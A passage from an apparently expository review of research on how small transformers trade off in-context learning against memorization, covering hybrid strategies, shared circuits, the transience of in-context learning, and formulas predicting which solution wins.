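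Four tests separate these strategies. For example, suppose that classes A, B and C have the labels 24, 25 and 26 in training, and that the target is a drawing of A:

| Test | Context | Copying gives | Recall gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| New labels | A–0, B–1 | 0 | 24, which is not an option |
| Flipped labels | A–25, B–24 | 25 | 24 |
| Label without its drawing | B–24, C–26 | no match to copy | 24 |
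| Neither label nor drawing | B–25, C–26 | no match to copy | 24 |

In the first three tests, Singh and colleagues compared only the network's scores for the two labels in the context, so guessing gives 50%.

In-context learning appeared early and later faded. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, the network had both strategies. When the labels in the context were flipped, it mostly followed the context at first, but by the end it always gave the labels from training.

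### The hybrid strategy

In-context learning gave way to a hybrid of context use and memorization, which Singh and colleagues call "context-constrained in-weights learning". By the end of training, the network chose the right label 98.7% of the time when the context contained the label without its drawing. But when the label was missing too, the network found it among the 12,800 possible labels only 0.08% of the time, even after much longer training. Training never required the network to produce a label missing from the context, because the correct label was always one of the two there.

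The heads in the second layer carry out the hybrid by attending from the target to its label, regardless of the drawing beside that label, and copying the label to the output. To confirm this, Singh and colleagues set the attention of one head at a time by hand. The more attention they moved to a label, the more the head's output shifted the prediction toward that label.

This strategy needs only one layer, and a one-layer network trained on the same data learned it just as well. In the two-layer network, however, the second layer depended heavily on the first. An attention head compares a query vector from the attending position with a key vector from each earlier position, and then collects a value vector from the positions that match. Singh and colleagues removed the first layer's contribution to each of these in turn and measured accuracy on the test with the label but not its drawing:

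| First-layer contribution removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.7% |
| Direct contribution to the output | 98.5% |
| To the second layer's queries | 95.4% |
| To its values | 59.3% |
| To its keys | 57.5% |

Without the first layer's contribution to keys or values, the network did little better than guessing. An induction head also depends on the first layer, because the second layer can find the right label only after the first has copied each drawing to the position of its label. The hybrid doesn't need the first layer, but its dependence would make sense if it had taken over the second layer of an induction head.

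### The same second layer with a different first layer

To test this, Singh and colleagues took the second layer and output weights from the end of training, when the network relied on the hybrid, and put them into every earlier checkpoint from the same run. This barely changed the network's behavior at checkpoints after the initial plateau, even those that learned in context. The hybrid's second layer can therefore carry out in-context learning if it has the right first layer.

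They also did the reverse, combining the first layer from one checkpoint with the second layer from later ones. The network behaved as it had at the first layer's checkpoint, no matter how much later the second layer was saved. Together, the two experiments are strong evidence that the switch from one strategy to the other happens in the first layer.

In the first layer, each label attends to the drawing before it while the network learns in context, and later attends to itself. Singh and colleagues suggest that the first layer then turns each label into a representation of a typical drawing of its class. The second layer could work the same way in both strategies, comparing the target with the drawing represented at each label's position and copying the label whose drawing matches best. The only difference would be whether that drawing came from the context or from memory. Singh and colleagues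 could not verify this directly, but it would explain why the second layer hardly needs to change.

### How the hybrid helps in-context learning emerge

To investigate why in-context learning appears at all if the hybrid eventually wins, Singh and colleagues trained a new network on data where they reassigned the labels at random in every sequence, so that only in-context learning works. This network got stuck on a long plateau, which shows that in-context learning emerged faster when another strategy was also available.

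*What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?* (2024), an earlier study by most of the same researchers, offers a reason for the plateau. It divides the work of an induction head into five steps, carried out by three interacting subcircuits. The loss stays high until all three work, so a network that starts with one of them already working should learn sooner.

Singh and colleagues therefore repeated the training with the second layer and output weights fixed at their final values from the ordinary run. The network now learned in context quickly. But the ordinary run had also learned in context for a while, which could have shaped those weights. To rule this out, they trained another network only on sequences that contained the correct label without a matching drawing, so that only the hybrid strategy worked. They then tried second layers from various points in that run in new networks.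 Only those saved between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training allowed a new network to learn in context. The later ones had probably become too specialized.

The hybrid helps only while it is incomplete. Singh and colleagues trained networks only on the hybrid, then continued their training on the ordinary data. Networks continued from early checkpoints still went through a period of in-context learning, but those continued from later checkpoints, in which the hybrid had fully formed, never did.

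The hybrid doesn't seem to need help from in-context learning. In another run, the first layer could not attend to the previous position, which prevented in-context learning, but the hybrid developed on nearly the same schedule. If the two strategies only competed, removing in-context learning should have sped up the hybrid. Either competition was weak at this stage, or the benefit of removing it was roughly offset by the loss of some help from in-context learning.

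These experiments show that learning the hybrid strategy can produce a second layer that in-context learning can use. They don't show how much of that layer comes from the hybrid in an ordinary run, where both strategies reduce the loss and help train the layer. The result also depends on how the network represents position. With two other common methods, the two-layer network did not acquire in-context learning on this task.

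### A model with shared parts

Singh and colleagues put these interactions into a small mathematical model with four vectors, a, b, c and d. The vector a stands for the first layer's role in in-context learning, d for its role in the hybrid, and b and c for the second layer that both strategies use. Each has a target value, marked with a star. The errors of the two strategies are

P = ‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖² for in-context learning

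Q = ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖² for the hybrid

The product a⊗b⊗c is an array of every product of one entry from a, one from b and one from c. It matches its target only when all three vectors fit together, just as an induction head works only when all its parts do. Gradient descent minimizes the loss

L = (P + μ) Q + α‖a⊗d‖²

The last term, whose strength is α, is large only when a and d are both large. It represents the conflict in the first layer, where attention to the previous position leaves less attention for a label's own position. The constant μ gives the hybrid an advantage in the long run, because only the hybrid can make the first term zero when μ is positive. If μ is zero, learning either strategy perfectly also makes that term zero.

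The gradients show how competition and cooperation combine. The gradient of the first term with respect to the shared vector b is

Q · ∂P/∂b + (P + μ) · ∂Q/∂b

so both strategies train b, and the same is true of c. But a receives a gradient from P multiplied by Q, and d receives one from Q multiplied by P + μ. Each strategy therefore learns more slowly as the other improves, much as in Nguyen and Reddy's model. For example, if μ is 0.1 and P falls from 1 to 0, the multiplier on the hybrid's gradient falls from 1.1 to 0.1. The hybrid slows down but doesn't stop. As it improves, Q approaches zero, and so does the gradient that keeps a near its target. The conflict term then pushes a to zero, and in-context learning disappears.

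In their simulations, a, b and c had 20 entries each, while d had 160 to make the hybrid slower to learn. Both μ and α were 0.1. In-context learning appeared first and the hybrid later replaced it, as in the transformer. With some random starting values, however, the model never left its plateau.

This agreement is weak evidence by itself, because Singh and colleagues chose the sizes and constants to favor one strategy early and the other later. But the model also showed something they had not planned, a brief rise in the hybrid's error when in-context learning was almost complete. They then checked the transformer's loss curves and found a similar bump. The model doesn't include the number of tasks or the context length, so it can't predict a task threshold.

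### Making in-context learning last

According to the model, in-context learning should persist if μ is zero, that is, if it is as accurate as the hybrid in the long run and still faster to learn. Singh and colleagues suspected that in-context learning was less accurate because it had to match two different drawings of the same character, while the hybrid matched the target to a fixed label. They changed the data so that the matching drawing in the context was identical to the target. Each class still had 20 drawings, so the hybrid was no easier or harder than before.

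In-context learning then emerged and stayed. On flipped labels, the network kept following the context to the end of training. The same change also worked in a 12-layer transformer with MLPs and eight labelled drawings in each context, where in-context learning showed no sign of decline when the drawings matched. That result is less conclusive, because in-context learning had not completely faded in the comparison run either.

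This result helps reconcile the two lines of research. In Nguyen and Reddy's task, the context always contains an exact copy of the target, so copying is as accurate as memorizing. Their networks lost in-context learning only when the penalty on large weights was heavier for the attention head than for the MLP.

### Shared parts in other networks

Solutions also share parts in other small transformers, but not always the same parts. In Gibson and colleagues' Markov-chain network, counting transitions and memorizing from transitions both rely on the first layer's attention to the previous state but use the second layer differently. The reverse is true in Singh and colleagues' network, where the second layer stays the same and the first changes.

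At the task threshold, the induction head competes with memorizing from state frequencies, which doesn't use the same attention, so the two solutions have less in common. Shared parts could matter more later, when a network that counts transitions switches to memorizing from transitions, because it already has the first layer it needs.

Two generalizing circuits can also compete or cooperate. Musat and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer with one head per layer, which can form an induction head from any two of its layers. The circuits in layers 1 and 2 and in layers 1 and 3 use the same first-layer attention, and changing the starting weights shifted the outcome gradually from one to the other. The shift from either of these to the circuit in layers 2 and 3, which uses the layers differently, was sharp. A head start for one circuit sometimes favored another. For example, a large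 starting weight that belonged only to the circuit in layers 1 and 2 helped the circuit in layers 1 and 3. When circuits interact like this, their separate learning speeds may not be enough to predict which one forms.

A hybrid doesn't always come last, either. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) trained a network of two attention layers followed by an MLP on three tasks that gave different labels to the same 64 classes of item. The context held four labelled items from one task, but not the target, so the network had to identify the task and recall the target's label. It first ignored the context and reached 30–40% accuracy. It then used the context's labels but not its items, which raised accuracy to about 75%, and finally used the items and labels together and reached 100%.

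Labels alone can help by elimination. If there are only two tasks, the target's label might be 5 in one and 8 in the other. When no two items in a task share a label and another item in the context has the label 8, the target's label must be 5. Like Singh and colleagues' hybrid, this intermediate strategy combines stored associations with the labels in the context. But it is less accurate than the strategy that uses full item-label pairs, which probably explains why it is temporary here. With two heads per layer, one head specialized in ignoring the context and another in using the full pairs, so a network with more heads may be less restricted to one strategy.

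### What remains of the additive model

Nguyen and Reddy's model adds the outputs of the two circuits, and they tested a consequence of this that bears on independence. Once a network has learned to copy with a readout strength of w, its loss on novel items is about e^(−w). If the target has no copy in the context, the attention head still reads a label from some other item. That label is wrong about half the time, at a cost of about w, so the average loss is about w/2. It follows that

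loss without a copy ≈ −½ log(loss on novel items)

A loss of 0.01 on novel items, for example, implies a loss of about 2.3 without a copy. Networks that learned in context and later lost the ability followed this relation closely. This supports the assumption that the outputs add, but the outputs of two circuits that share weights could also add.

The two models' predictions differ most clearly for data that a network cannot memorize. If memorization only competes with in-context learning, a network should generalize fastest on such data, but the network in Singh and colleagues' experiment got stuck. Nguyen and Reddy's networks, however, learned to copy when trained on such data. In the Markov-chain task, very large pools should have delayed the induction head if memorization had been helping, and they did not. So memorization did help in Singh and colleagues' network, but in-context learning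 does not always require that help.

Singh and colleagues' network has no MLPs, which explains part of the difference. Without an MLP to hold the labels, a network has to store most of its associations in the same layers that learn in context. When Singh and colleagues added MLPs, pure memorization became much more common with few classes and few drawings, but in their main setting the strategies rose and fell much as before. They did not trace the circuits in these networks, so we don't know whether the strategies still shared the second layer. Gibson and colleagues' network shows that MLPs don't guarantee separate circuits.

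The differences between the tasks probably matter as much. Copying in Nguyen and Reddy's task needs only one attention layer, so it doesn't lack a component that memorization could provide. Their task also has only two labels, and a context of 100 items almost always contains both, so their tests could not have distinguished a hybrid from pure memorization. In the task with 12,800 labels, choosing between the two labels in the context is far easier than recalling the right one without the context, which favors learning the hybrid.

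Some of the additive model's predictions still hold when circuits share parts. A fully formed hybrid still prevents in-context learning, and a larger pool of classes still favors in-context learning. When Singh and colleagues reduced the pool from 12,800 classes to 1,600, in-context learning was weaker, and when they also limited each class to five drawings, it did not emerge. They attribute this to the hybrid forming too quickly, which is consistent with the speed account.

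The exact threshold law is less likely to hold if the circuits share parts, because it compares how long each circuit takes to learn on its own, and those times may change when the circuits train together. The close match between the predicted and measured exponents suggests that sharing was negligible in Nguyen and Reddy's network, but it doesn't justify applying the law to other networks.

*Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding* (2026) proposes reducing the conflict by representing the context and the target in separate spaces. This should help if the two strategies interfere through shared representations, but it could also remove the parts that let one help the other.

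Sharing also suggests that a larger pool of classes might not always favor in-context learning. As the number of classes grows, the hybrid should form more slowly. This gives in-context learning more time to develop but also delays the second layer that in-context learning relies on. With a large enough pool, the network might get stuck on the same plateau as when the labels changed in every sequence. Testing this would require pools much larger than 12,800 classes.

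## When memorization returns after generalization

A network that has learned to generalize can lose the ability if training continues, which researchers call transience. The hybrid strategy can replace in-context learning, but in-context learning also fades in very different networks and tasks, probably for more than one reason.

### The discovery of transience

Until 2023, researchers generally assumed that once a network had acquired in-context learning, it would keep it. An earlier study of image classification had stopped training after 500,000 steps, before in-context learning peaked. That study saw the ability fade when some training contexts contained no match for the target, but in that case the network has to memorize labels anyway. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained networks for up to 50 million steps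 and found that in-context learning also fades when every context contains a match.

The data had 1,600 classes of handwritten characters, each with 20 drawings and one fixed label. Each context contained eight labelled drawings, three from the target's class and three from one other class. The network had 12 layers and vectors of 64 numbers. The test for in-context learning randomly assigned the labels 0 and 1 to two classes in each sequence, so stored labels were useless.

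Accuracy on this test rose and then declined while the training loss kept falling, so the loss alone would not have revealed the decline. Over the same period, the network slowly got better at labelling targets that had no match in the context, which requires stored labels.

Making the network deeper did not consistently help. Making it wider raised the peak of in-context learning and slowed its decline. The benefit of width is a little surprising, because wider networks are also better at memorizing, and in the Markov-chain task greater width favored memorization. Singh and colleagues suggest that the two solutions compete for space in the network's vectors and that wider vectors relieve the competition. As evidence, they found that width consistently helped networks that could only memorize, but not networks that could only learn in context.

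The data mattered more, and with more classes, in-context learning peaked higher and declined more slowly. With more drawings per class, it also peaked higher at first, but declined more steeply. Singh and colleagues compared the two directly by dividing 256,000 drawings into either 12,800 classes of 20 or 1,600 classes of 160. In-context learning was stronger and lasted longer with 12,800 classes, perhaps because each class appears less often and takes longer to memorize.

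Moderately skewed data had a similar effect. When class frequencies followed Zipf's law with an exponent of 1, in-context learning peaked much later and then declined slowly. With an exponent of 2, where a single class makes up about 61% of the data, in-context learning never appeared. None of these changes stopped the decline altogether.

### When both solutions fit the data equally well

Nguyen and Reddy's classification task is the simplest case to analyze, because copying and memorizing can both bring the training loss as close to zero as we like. Once the attention head has learned to copy, nearly all its attention goes to the target's copy. For a target with the label +1, the model's total logit is then φ + w, where φ is the MLP's logit and w is the head's readout strength. The loss on this target is log(1 + e^(−φ−w)), or about e^(−φ)e^(−w) when the total is large. The two labels are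 symmetric, so averaging over the pool gives

L ≈ c₃e^(−w), where c₃ is the average of e^(−φ)

c₃ measures what the MLP has not yet memorized. It starts at about 1, when the MLP is guessing, and falls toward 0. In Nguyen and Reddy's separate experiments with MLPs, it fell below 0.00001.

Increasing w always lowers this loss, however small c₃ is. Memorization therefore slows the growth of w but cannot reverse it, and in-context learning should last forever. For it to fade, something else has to push w down. Nguyen and Reddy add a penalty of λw²/2 on the readout strength, which gives

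dw/dt = c₃e^(−w) − λw

The two terms balance when we^w = c₃/λ. The solution is

w = W(c₃/λ)

where W is the Lambert function. W(x) is the number that gives x when multiplied by its own exponential. For λ = 0.001, the values are:

| c₃ (not yet memorized) | c₃/λ | w |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 5.2 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 3.4 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 1.7 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.57 |

As the MLP memorizes, the attention head has less error to correct, but the penalty on a large w stays the same. So w shrinks, and in-context learning is essentially gone once c₃ is about as small as λ. Accuracy on novel items may drop sooner, because the MLP also produces logits for items it has never seen, with signs unrelated to the true labels. When one of these logits is larger than w, it can override the copied label.

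A stronger penalty should make in-context learning fade sooner. At the balance point, the remaining loss, c₃e^(−w), equals λw, so a larger λ leaves more error for the MLP to learn from. Nguyen and Reddy confirmed the effect in their transformer by varying the penalty on the attention layer. With a weak penalty, some runs ended before in-context learning faded. A strong enough penalty can stop it from developing.

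In the transformer, the penalty had to be heavier on the attention head than on the MLP, which makes sense because a penalty on the MLP also limits how small c₃ can get. However, the formula covers only a penalty on w, and Nguyen and Reddy caution that the effects are hard to separate in a real transformer, where the head's output may pass through the MLP.

The same model relates the network's losses on its two tests. While the network still copies, its loss on targets without a copy is about −½ log(loss on novel items), as the previous section explained. After copying has faded, the two losses trade places. Suppose the MLP's logits have a typical size of ξ. The loss on stored items is then about e^(−ξ). On novel items the sign is wrong half the time, at a cost of about ξ, for an average of ξ/2. Therefore

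loss on novel items ≈ −½ log(loss without a copy)

If the loss on stored items is 0.01, the loss on novel items is about 2.3. A network that gave both labels even odds would have a loss of only 0.69, so a network that has lost in-context learning often gives the wrong label a high probability on novel items.

Nguyen and Reddy's transformers also closely followed this relation. Because the relation contains neither λ nor c₃, this fit isn't evidence that the penalty made in-context learning fade.

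### When memorizing fits the data better

In linear regression and the Markov-chain task, the memorizing solution has a strictly lower training loss than the generalizing one. In the earlier example, with slopes of +1 and −1, a noise variance of 0.25 and four points in the context, the average squared error on the pool's tasks is about 0.31 for ridge regression and almost exactly 0.25, the unavoidable noise, for the memorizing solution. Further training cannot close this gap as long as the network uses ridge regression.

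The gap keeps pushing training toward memorization. In the classification task, the gain from memorizing shrinks toward zero as copying improves, but in regression it levels off at 0.06. Memorization should therefore be able to return even without a penalty on weights, if the network can store enough of the pool.

This contrast is an inference from how the tasks are set up. A direct test would train the same network on both kinds of task, with and without a penalty.

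Existing evidence fits this account. In regression, Raventós and colleagues' networks approached ridge regression, then moved back toward the memorizing solution if the pool of training tasks was below their threshold. Gibson and colleagues' networks did the same with Markov chains, but the delay grew sharply as the pool approached the second threshold, above which memorization appears never to return. *Understanding the Transient Nature of In-Context Learning* also reports transience with a mixture of Markov chains. In *Surprising Deviations from Bayesian View in In-Context Learning*, Panwar et al. (2023) trained transformers on several families of functions and found that they first generalized to the full distribution of tasks, then lost that ability as they fit the training distribution. Turnbull and Simon go further and regard the generalizing stage as unfinished memorization.

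Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) give the clearest example without a weight penalty in *Softmax > Linear*. Their task assigns each point on a sphere to the nearest of five hidden class vectors. The network sees 30 labelled points and must classify another. To make memorization possible, they built all training sequences from K sets of class vectors and added an MLP after the single attention layer. They report using Adam's default settings, which include no weight penalty.

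With K = 2 training sets, the network memorized immediately. With 4, 8 or 16 sets, it first learned in context and then gradually lost the ability. With 512 or 2,048, in-context learning lasted longer. In the run with 16 sets, accuracy on the training sets kept improving while accuracy on new sets fell. Memorizing has an advantage here because 30 points locate the borders between classes only roughly, while stored class vectors determine them exactly.

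### Which cause explains the original discovery?

Singh and colleagues saw in-context learning fade on handwritten characters with no weight penalty, which cannot happen in Nguyen and Reddy's model. The two tasks otherwise seem similar, since in both the context always contains the answer and the network can also memorize it.

Singh and colleagues suggest that memorization returns because attention always leaves some weight on items that don't match, so the copied answer is never quite certain. Stored labels don't have this problem, and even small gains in certainty lower the training loss. If this explanation is right, memorizing fits slightly better in the long run, and the case is closer to regression than it looks. Their later work supports it, since in-context learning persisted when they made the matching drawing identical to the target and therefore easier to match.

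In Singh and colleagues' experiments, a penalty on all the weights had the opposite effect from the one it had in Nguyen and Reddy's model. As they strengthened the penalty, in-context learning declined more slowly and then stopped declining, at least within 50 million steps. The little that the network had memorized faded instead. When the penalty was too strong, in-context learning became transient again.

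Singh and colleagues tried the weight penalty because the transience of in-context learning resembles grokking in reverse. In grokking, a network memorizes first and generalizes only after much more training, and weight penalties can help it generalize. The researchers conclude that in-context learning requires smaller weights overall than memorizing, so a uniform penalty favors it.

In-context learning still faded when they penalized only the attention layers, but it lasted longer when they penalized only the MLPs or only the part of the network that processes the images. This agrees with Nguyen and Reddy's model, where the outcome depends on which solution is penalized more.

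### Choosing the predictor with the lower error

*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a theory that treats transience as a switch between two predictors. One is a table that stores a separate prediction for every item. The other averages the labels in the context, giving more weight to items that resemble the target. For each input, a gate selects whichever predictor has the lower expected error on new data.

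The table improves with experience. After it has seen an item n times, its loss exceeds the minimum by roughly

((C − 1)/2) · (log n)/n

where C is the number of possible labels. The context predictor's loss has a floor, because its attention can be only so sharp and the irrelevant labels always receive some of it.

Chan and colleagues give an example with ten labels, eight labelled items in the context, and a 99.9% chance that an item has its usual label. If four of the eight labels are irrelevant, the context predictor's loss is at least about 0.13, and by the formula the table does better after roughly 200 examples of an item. If only one label is irrelevant, the minimum loss is about 0.03, and the table needs roughly 1,900 examples. The model therefore uses the context for rare items and memory for common ones. With more training, it sees the rare items often enough to use memory for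 them too.

Chan and colleagues show that although a real network has no direct access to its error on new data, its running losses can serve as test results if it predicts each fresh sequence before learning from it. They prove that suitable gradient methods then do almost as well, on average, as the best fixed choice of predictor for each input.

The theory leaves out the time needed to learn the context predictor, so it doesn't explain the plateau or the task threshold. Its gate also makes a separate choice for each input, whereas a transformer may have to make the same choice for many similar inputs.

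To test the theory, they trained two-layer transformers on five common classes, which made up 90% of the data, and five rare ones. They estimated the errors of in-context learning and memorization by training two separate networks, one on contexts that always contained the target's class and one on contexts that never did. As the dataset grew, the transformer lost in-context learning at about the point where the memorizing network became as accurate as the in-context one. It lost in-context learning sooner for common classes, so for a while it used memory for those and the context for rare ones. With 95 rare classes instead of five, in-context learning lasted longer, and with enough noise in the inputs it never faded.

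With very noisy handwritten characters, the transformer lost in-context learning even though the memorizing network never achieved the lower error. This result does not fit the explanation that transformers return to memorization when it gives lower error.

The theory does not cover the case where both predictors can be perfect, and the experiments gave mixed results. With artificial data and a single labelled item that always matched the target's class, in-context learning persisted for millions of steps, but this case is unusually easy because the network only has to copy the one label it sees. With two labelled drawings of characters, in-context learning weakened after a few million steps but did not disappear.

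Label noise can favor either memorization or copying from the context. Suppose there are two possible labels, and each item has its usual label except with probability p. If the noise in the context and in the target's answer is independent, copying from one matching example is wrong with probability 2p(1 − p), because it fails when either the example or the target, but not both, has the unusual label. Always giving the usual label is wrong with probability p. For p = 0.1, the error rates are 18% and 10%, so training should favor memorization. If the example and the answer always share their noise, copying is never wrong, while memorization still fails 10% of the time.

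Chan and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a language model with 1.8 billion parameters, on eight questions about where a person lives. They then told both the original and fine-tuned models that each person lived in an invented city, Kjheergg, and asked the questions again. The original model answered "Kjheergg" all eight times. The fine-tuned model did so four times, gave the memorized city twice, and gave a garbled name twice. Memorized facts can therefore override the context in a real language model, although this result is little evidence of whether the model had become worse at learning in context generally.

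### Keeping or recovering in-context learning

Penalties and larger pools slow or discourage memorization. Another approach is to erase what the network has memorized. In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) apply this approach to structural in-context learning, their term for in-context learning that works even for symbols the network has never seen. For example, a reader can tell that "gluck" is a noun in "the gluck is wug" without knowing either word. To test a language model for this ability, they replaced word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the input, with random vectors.

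They used saved checkpoints of BERT-style language models to test whether the models' internal vectors still distinguished nouns from adjectives in such sentences. Accuracy rose early in training and then fell to chance. The same rise and fall appeared in Pythia-1.4B and in small transformers trained on an artificial version of the task. The small transformers often kept using the context for familiar words after they could no longer do so for random ones, so a test with familiar words alone would not have revealed the loss.

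Anand and colleagues prevented the return of memorization with active forgetting, an existing method that resets all the embeddings at regular intervals, here every 1,000 steps. The network can't rely on information stored in them, so it has to keep using the context. After enough training, the small networks were nearly perfect on unseen symbols, but they could no longer store useful information about common ones.

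To get both abilities, they stopped the resets partway through training. The network then memorized common symbols and still used the context for rare and unseen ones. Changing the number of steps with resets gave them rough control over the balance between memorization and use of context, though with too few the structural ability was sometimes lost. A weight penalty did not preserve the structural ability, although it had preserved ordinary in-context learning for Singh and colleagues.

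Anand and colleagues applied a related method to an already trained model, GPT-2 large. They fine-tuned it for 2,000 steps while replacing about 10% of the symbols with random embeddings, and restored the original embeddings after each update. The model became much better at simple logical arguments containing unseen symbols, while ordinary fine-tuning did not help. They describe this as a proof of concept and have not tried the method in large-scale training.

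In-context learning may also be partly recoverable after it fades. In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) trained three-block transformers on a small pool of linear regression tasks. The networks first improved on novel tasks, then got worse as they memorized the pool. The researchers then used Fisher information to edit the trained weights without retraining.

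Fisher information measures how strongly a network's output responds to a small change in its weights, averaged over many examples. It is high for a direction in weight space if moving the weights that way changes the output on most examples. If the change affects only one example in 1,000, averaging divides that effect by 1,000, so directions with low Fisher information are a natural place to look for memorized details.

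Bernstein and colleagues kept only the directions with the highest Fisher information in one part of the network at a time. In the second block's MLP, this made the network worse on the memorized tasks but substantially better on novel ones, recovering about half the difference between the final network and the best one from earlier in training. In the same block's attention layer, the edit only made performance worse.

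The recovery suggests that memorization had partly hidden the generalizing solution without destroying it. It also agrees with Singh and colleagues' finding that penalizing the MLPs makes in-context learning last longer. But half the loss remained, and the researchers warn that the separation between layers may differ in larger models. The benefit also depends on how many directions are kept, and choosing that number would probably require novel tasks.

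Across these experiments, the fate of memorization depended on the following conditions:

| Condition | Memorization after generalization | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Both solutions fit equally well, with a heavier penalty on attention | Returns | Nguyen and Reddy |
| Both fit equally well, with no penalty on attention | Stays away, according to the model | Nguyen and Reddy |
| Memorizing fits better and the pool is of moderate size | Returns, apparently without a penalty | Dragutinović and colleagues |
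| More classes, or moderately skewed data | Delayed | Singh and colleagues |
| A moderate penalty on all weights | Stays away for as long as tested | Singh and colleagues |
| A pool above the second threshold | Appears to stay away | Gibson and colleagues |
| Regular resets of the embeddings | Stays away | Anand and colleagues |

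## Predicting the winner from fit, complexity and amount of data

The explanations so far describe how particular circuits develop during training. Other theories predict which solution a network will use from how well each solution fits the training data, how complex it is, and how much data the network has been trained on. Because they don't refer to circuits, a single theory of this kind could cover regression, classification and Markov chains, whose circuits have little in common.

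### A formula for the weights

Wurgaft and colleagues describe a network's prediction as a weighted average of the two solutions' predictions. If the memorizing solution predicts M and the generalizing one predicts G, the network should predict

pM + (1 − p)G

The weight p is the probability that an ideal Bayesian learner, after the same training, would assign to the memorizing solution. By Bayes' rule, the odds p/(1 − p) are the prior odds multiplied by how much more probable the training data are under the memorizing solution. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum.

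If the average loss per example is L_M for the memorizing solution and L_G for the generalizing one, then n examples add n(L_G − L_M) to the log odds in favor of memorizing. A network learns less from each example than an ideal learner would, so Wurgaft and colleagues replace n with an effective number of examples. They assume that the network's loss exceeds its final value by A/t^α after t training steps. The sum of this excess over t steps grows as t^(1−α), so they take the effective number of examples to be γt^(1−α), where γ is a constant. With α = 0.5, four times as much training provides only twice as much evidence.

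For the prior, they assume that networks prefer simple solutions. A solution with a complexity of C bits gets a prior probability proportional to 2^(−C^β), where β adjusts for the difference between a program's length and how hard it is for a transformer to implement. Putting the parts together gives

log(p/(1 − p)) = γt^(1−α)(L_G − L_M) − ln 2 · (C_M^β − C_G^β)

Ideally, C would be the length of the shortest program that implements the solution, but no algorithm can compute that length in general. To estimate it, Wurgaft and colleagues wrote each solution in Python, added any data it needs, compressed the result with four standard programs, and used the smallest compressed size. C_M grows with K because the memorizing solution needs a table of all K tasks, while C_G does not grow with K.

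That leaves three numbers to fit: α, β and γ. To see how the formula works, suppose that α is 0.5, γ is 1, the loss gap is 0.1 and the whole complexity term is 10:

| Training steps | Evidence term | Log odds | Weight on memorizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 5 | −5 | 0.7% |
| 6,400 | 8 | −2 | 12% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| 14,400 | 12 | 2 | 88% |
| 22,500 | 15 | 5 | 99.3% |

The simpler solution dominates early in training until the more accurate one takes over, a shift called transience. When the pool of tasks is very small, storing a table of them adds little complexity and the loss gap is large, so the model memorizes almost at once.

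The switch happens when the two terms are equal, at

t* = [complexity term / (γ(L_G − L_M))]^(1/(1−α))

A larger pool increases the complexity term and shrinks the loss gap, because the memorizing solution behaves increasingly like the generalizing one. The exponent, which is 2 in the example, amplifies both effects because it is greater than 1. If a larger pool doubled the complexity term and halved the loss gap, the switch would come 16 times later, at 160,000 steps. The time to transience should therefore grow faster than linearly with K, and as the loss gap approaches zero, it can exceed the length of any practical training run.

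### How well the formula fits

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on three kinds of task. In the simplest, each task is an urn with its own proportions of several types of ball, and the network sees a sequence of draws and predicts the next one. The other two were linear regression and a version of Nguyen and Reddy's classification task with noise added to the items. For each of 72 combinations of kind of task, context length, number of dimensions and MLP width, they trained transformers on 11 pool sizes, from 4 to 4,096 tasks. They fitted the three parameters to 80% of the combinations of pool size and training time and kept the other 20% for testing.

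The formula predicted the networks' outputs very well, including for the combinations it had not been fitted to. The researchers also directly measured where each network lay on a scale from 0 (the generalizing solution) to 1 (the memorizing solution), and compared this with p. They had not used these measurements to fit the formula.

| Task | Match with the networks' outputs | Correlation of p with measured closeness |
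|---|---|---|
| Urns | 0.97 (rank correlation) | 0.99 |
| Linear regression | 0.97 (share of variance explained) | 0.99 |
| Classification | 0.92 (agreement) | 0.98 |

All three parameters were necessary. Without α, the formula predicted that networks would memorize much too quickly, and without β, it penalized complexity far too heavily.

The formula only partly predicted the time to transience. In the urn task, this time grew faster than linearly with K, as predicted, but the network switched later than predicted in the last two observed transitions. The learning rate was also reduced during training in this experiment. At a constant learning rate, networks often stopped short of full memorization, contrary to the formula. Reducing the rate helped, but not reliably. In one regression experiment, it worked when the rate had first risen over 500 steps but failed when it had risen over 5,000.

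Wurgaft and colleagues dispute what Raventós and colleagues concluded about training above their task threshold, which is that more of it only makes a network more like ridge regression. When Wurgaft and colleagues trained regression networks on 256 and 512 tasks, the networks' predictions moved closer to both solutions but approached the memorizing one faster. Moving closer to ridge regression therefore doesn't rule out a slow return to memorization. But both task counts are well below the threshold of about 2,900 that Raventós and colleagues found for a network with vectors of the same width, so the experiment doesn't settle what happens above it.

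### Does the formula explain training?

Fitting so many networks with only three numbers is an achievement. Park and colleagues had also described networks as weighted averages of known solutions, but they fitted the weights separately for every pool size and training time, which would take more than 900 numbers for many of the 72 combinations. Unlike their method, the formula can also predict the weights for cases it was not fitted to.

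But the formula doesn't cover the early part of training. When t is zero, only the complexity term remains, so for a large pool nearly all the weight is on the generalizing solution. Taken literally, this means an untrained network generalizes perfectly. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore apply the formula only once a mixture of the two solutions describes the network well. By then the network has already left the plateau, so the formula can't explain how long the plateau lasts or why it ends.

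The fit also doesn't settle why networks learn this particular generalizing solution, a question Wurgaft and colleagues raise themselves. They answer that the solution is both simple and fairly accurate. That is plausible, but their formula compares only two candidates chosen in advance. The Markov-chain task needs at least four, and Gibson and colleagues calculated that counting transitions comes close to the best of them only in sequences of about 10,000 states. Wurgaft and colleagues expect that extending their formula to four solutions would be straightforward, but they have not done it.

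The theory also fits parameters to differences that an explanation should predict. Wider MLPs memorize more, and the formula matches this with a smaller β. But β has to be refitted for each width, and the theory doesn't explain why it falls as width increases. Wider networks might memorize more because they learn faster, because they can store more, or because they have a weaker bias toward simple solutions, as the smaller β implies.

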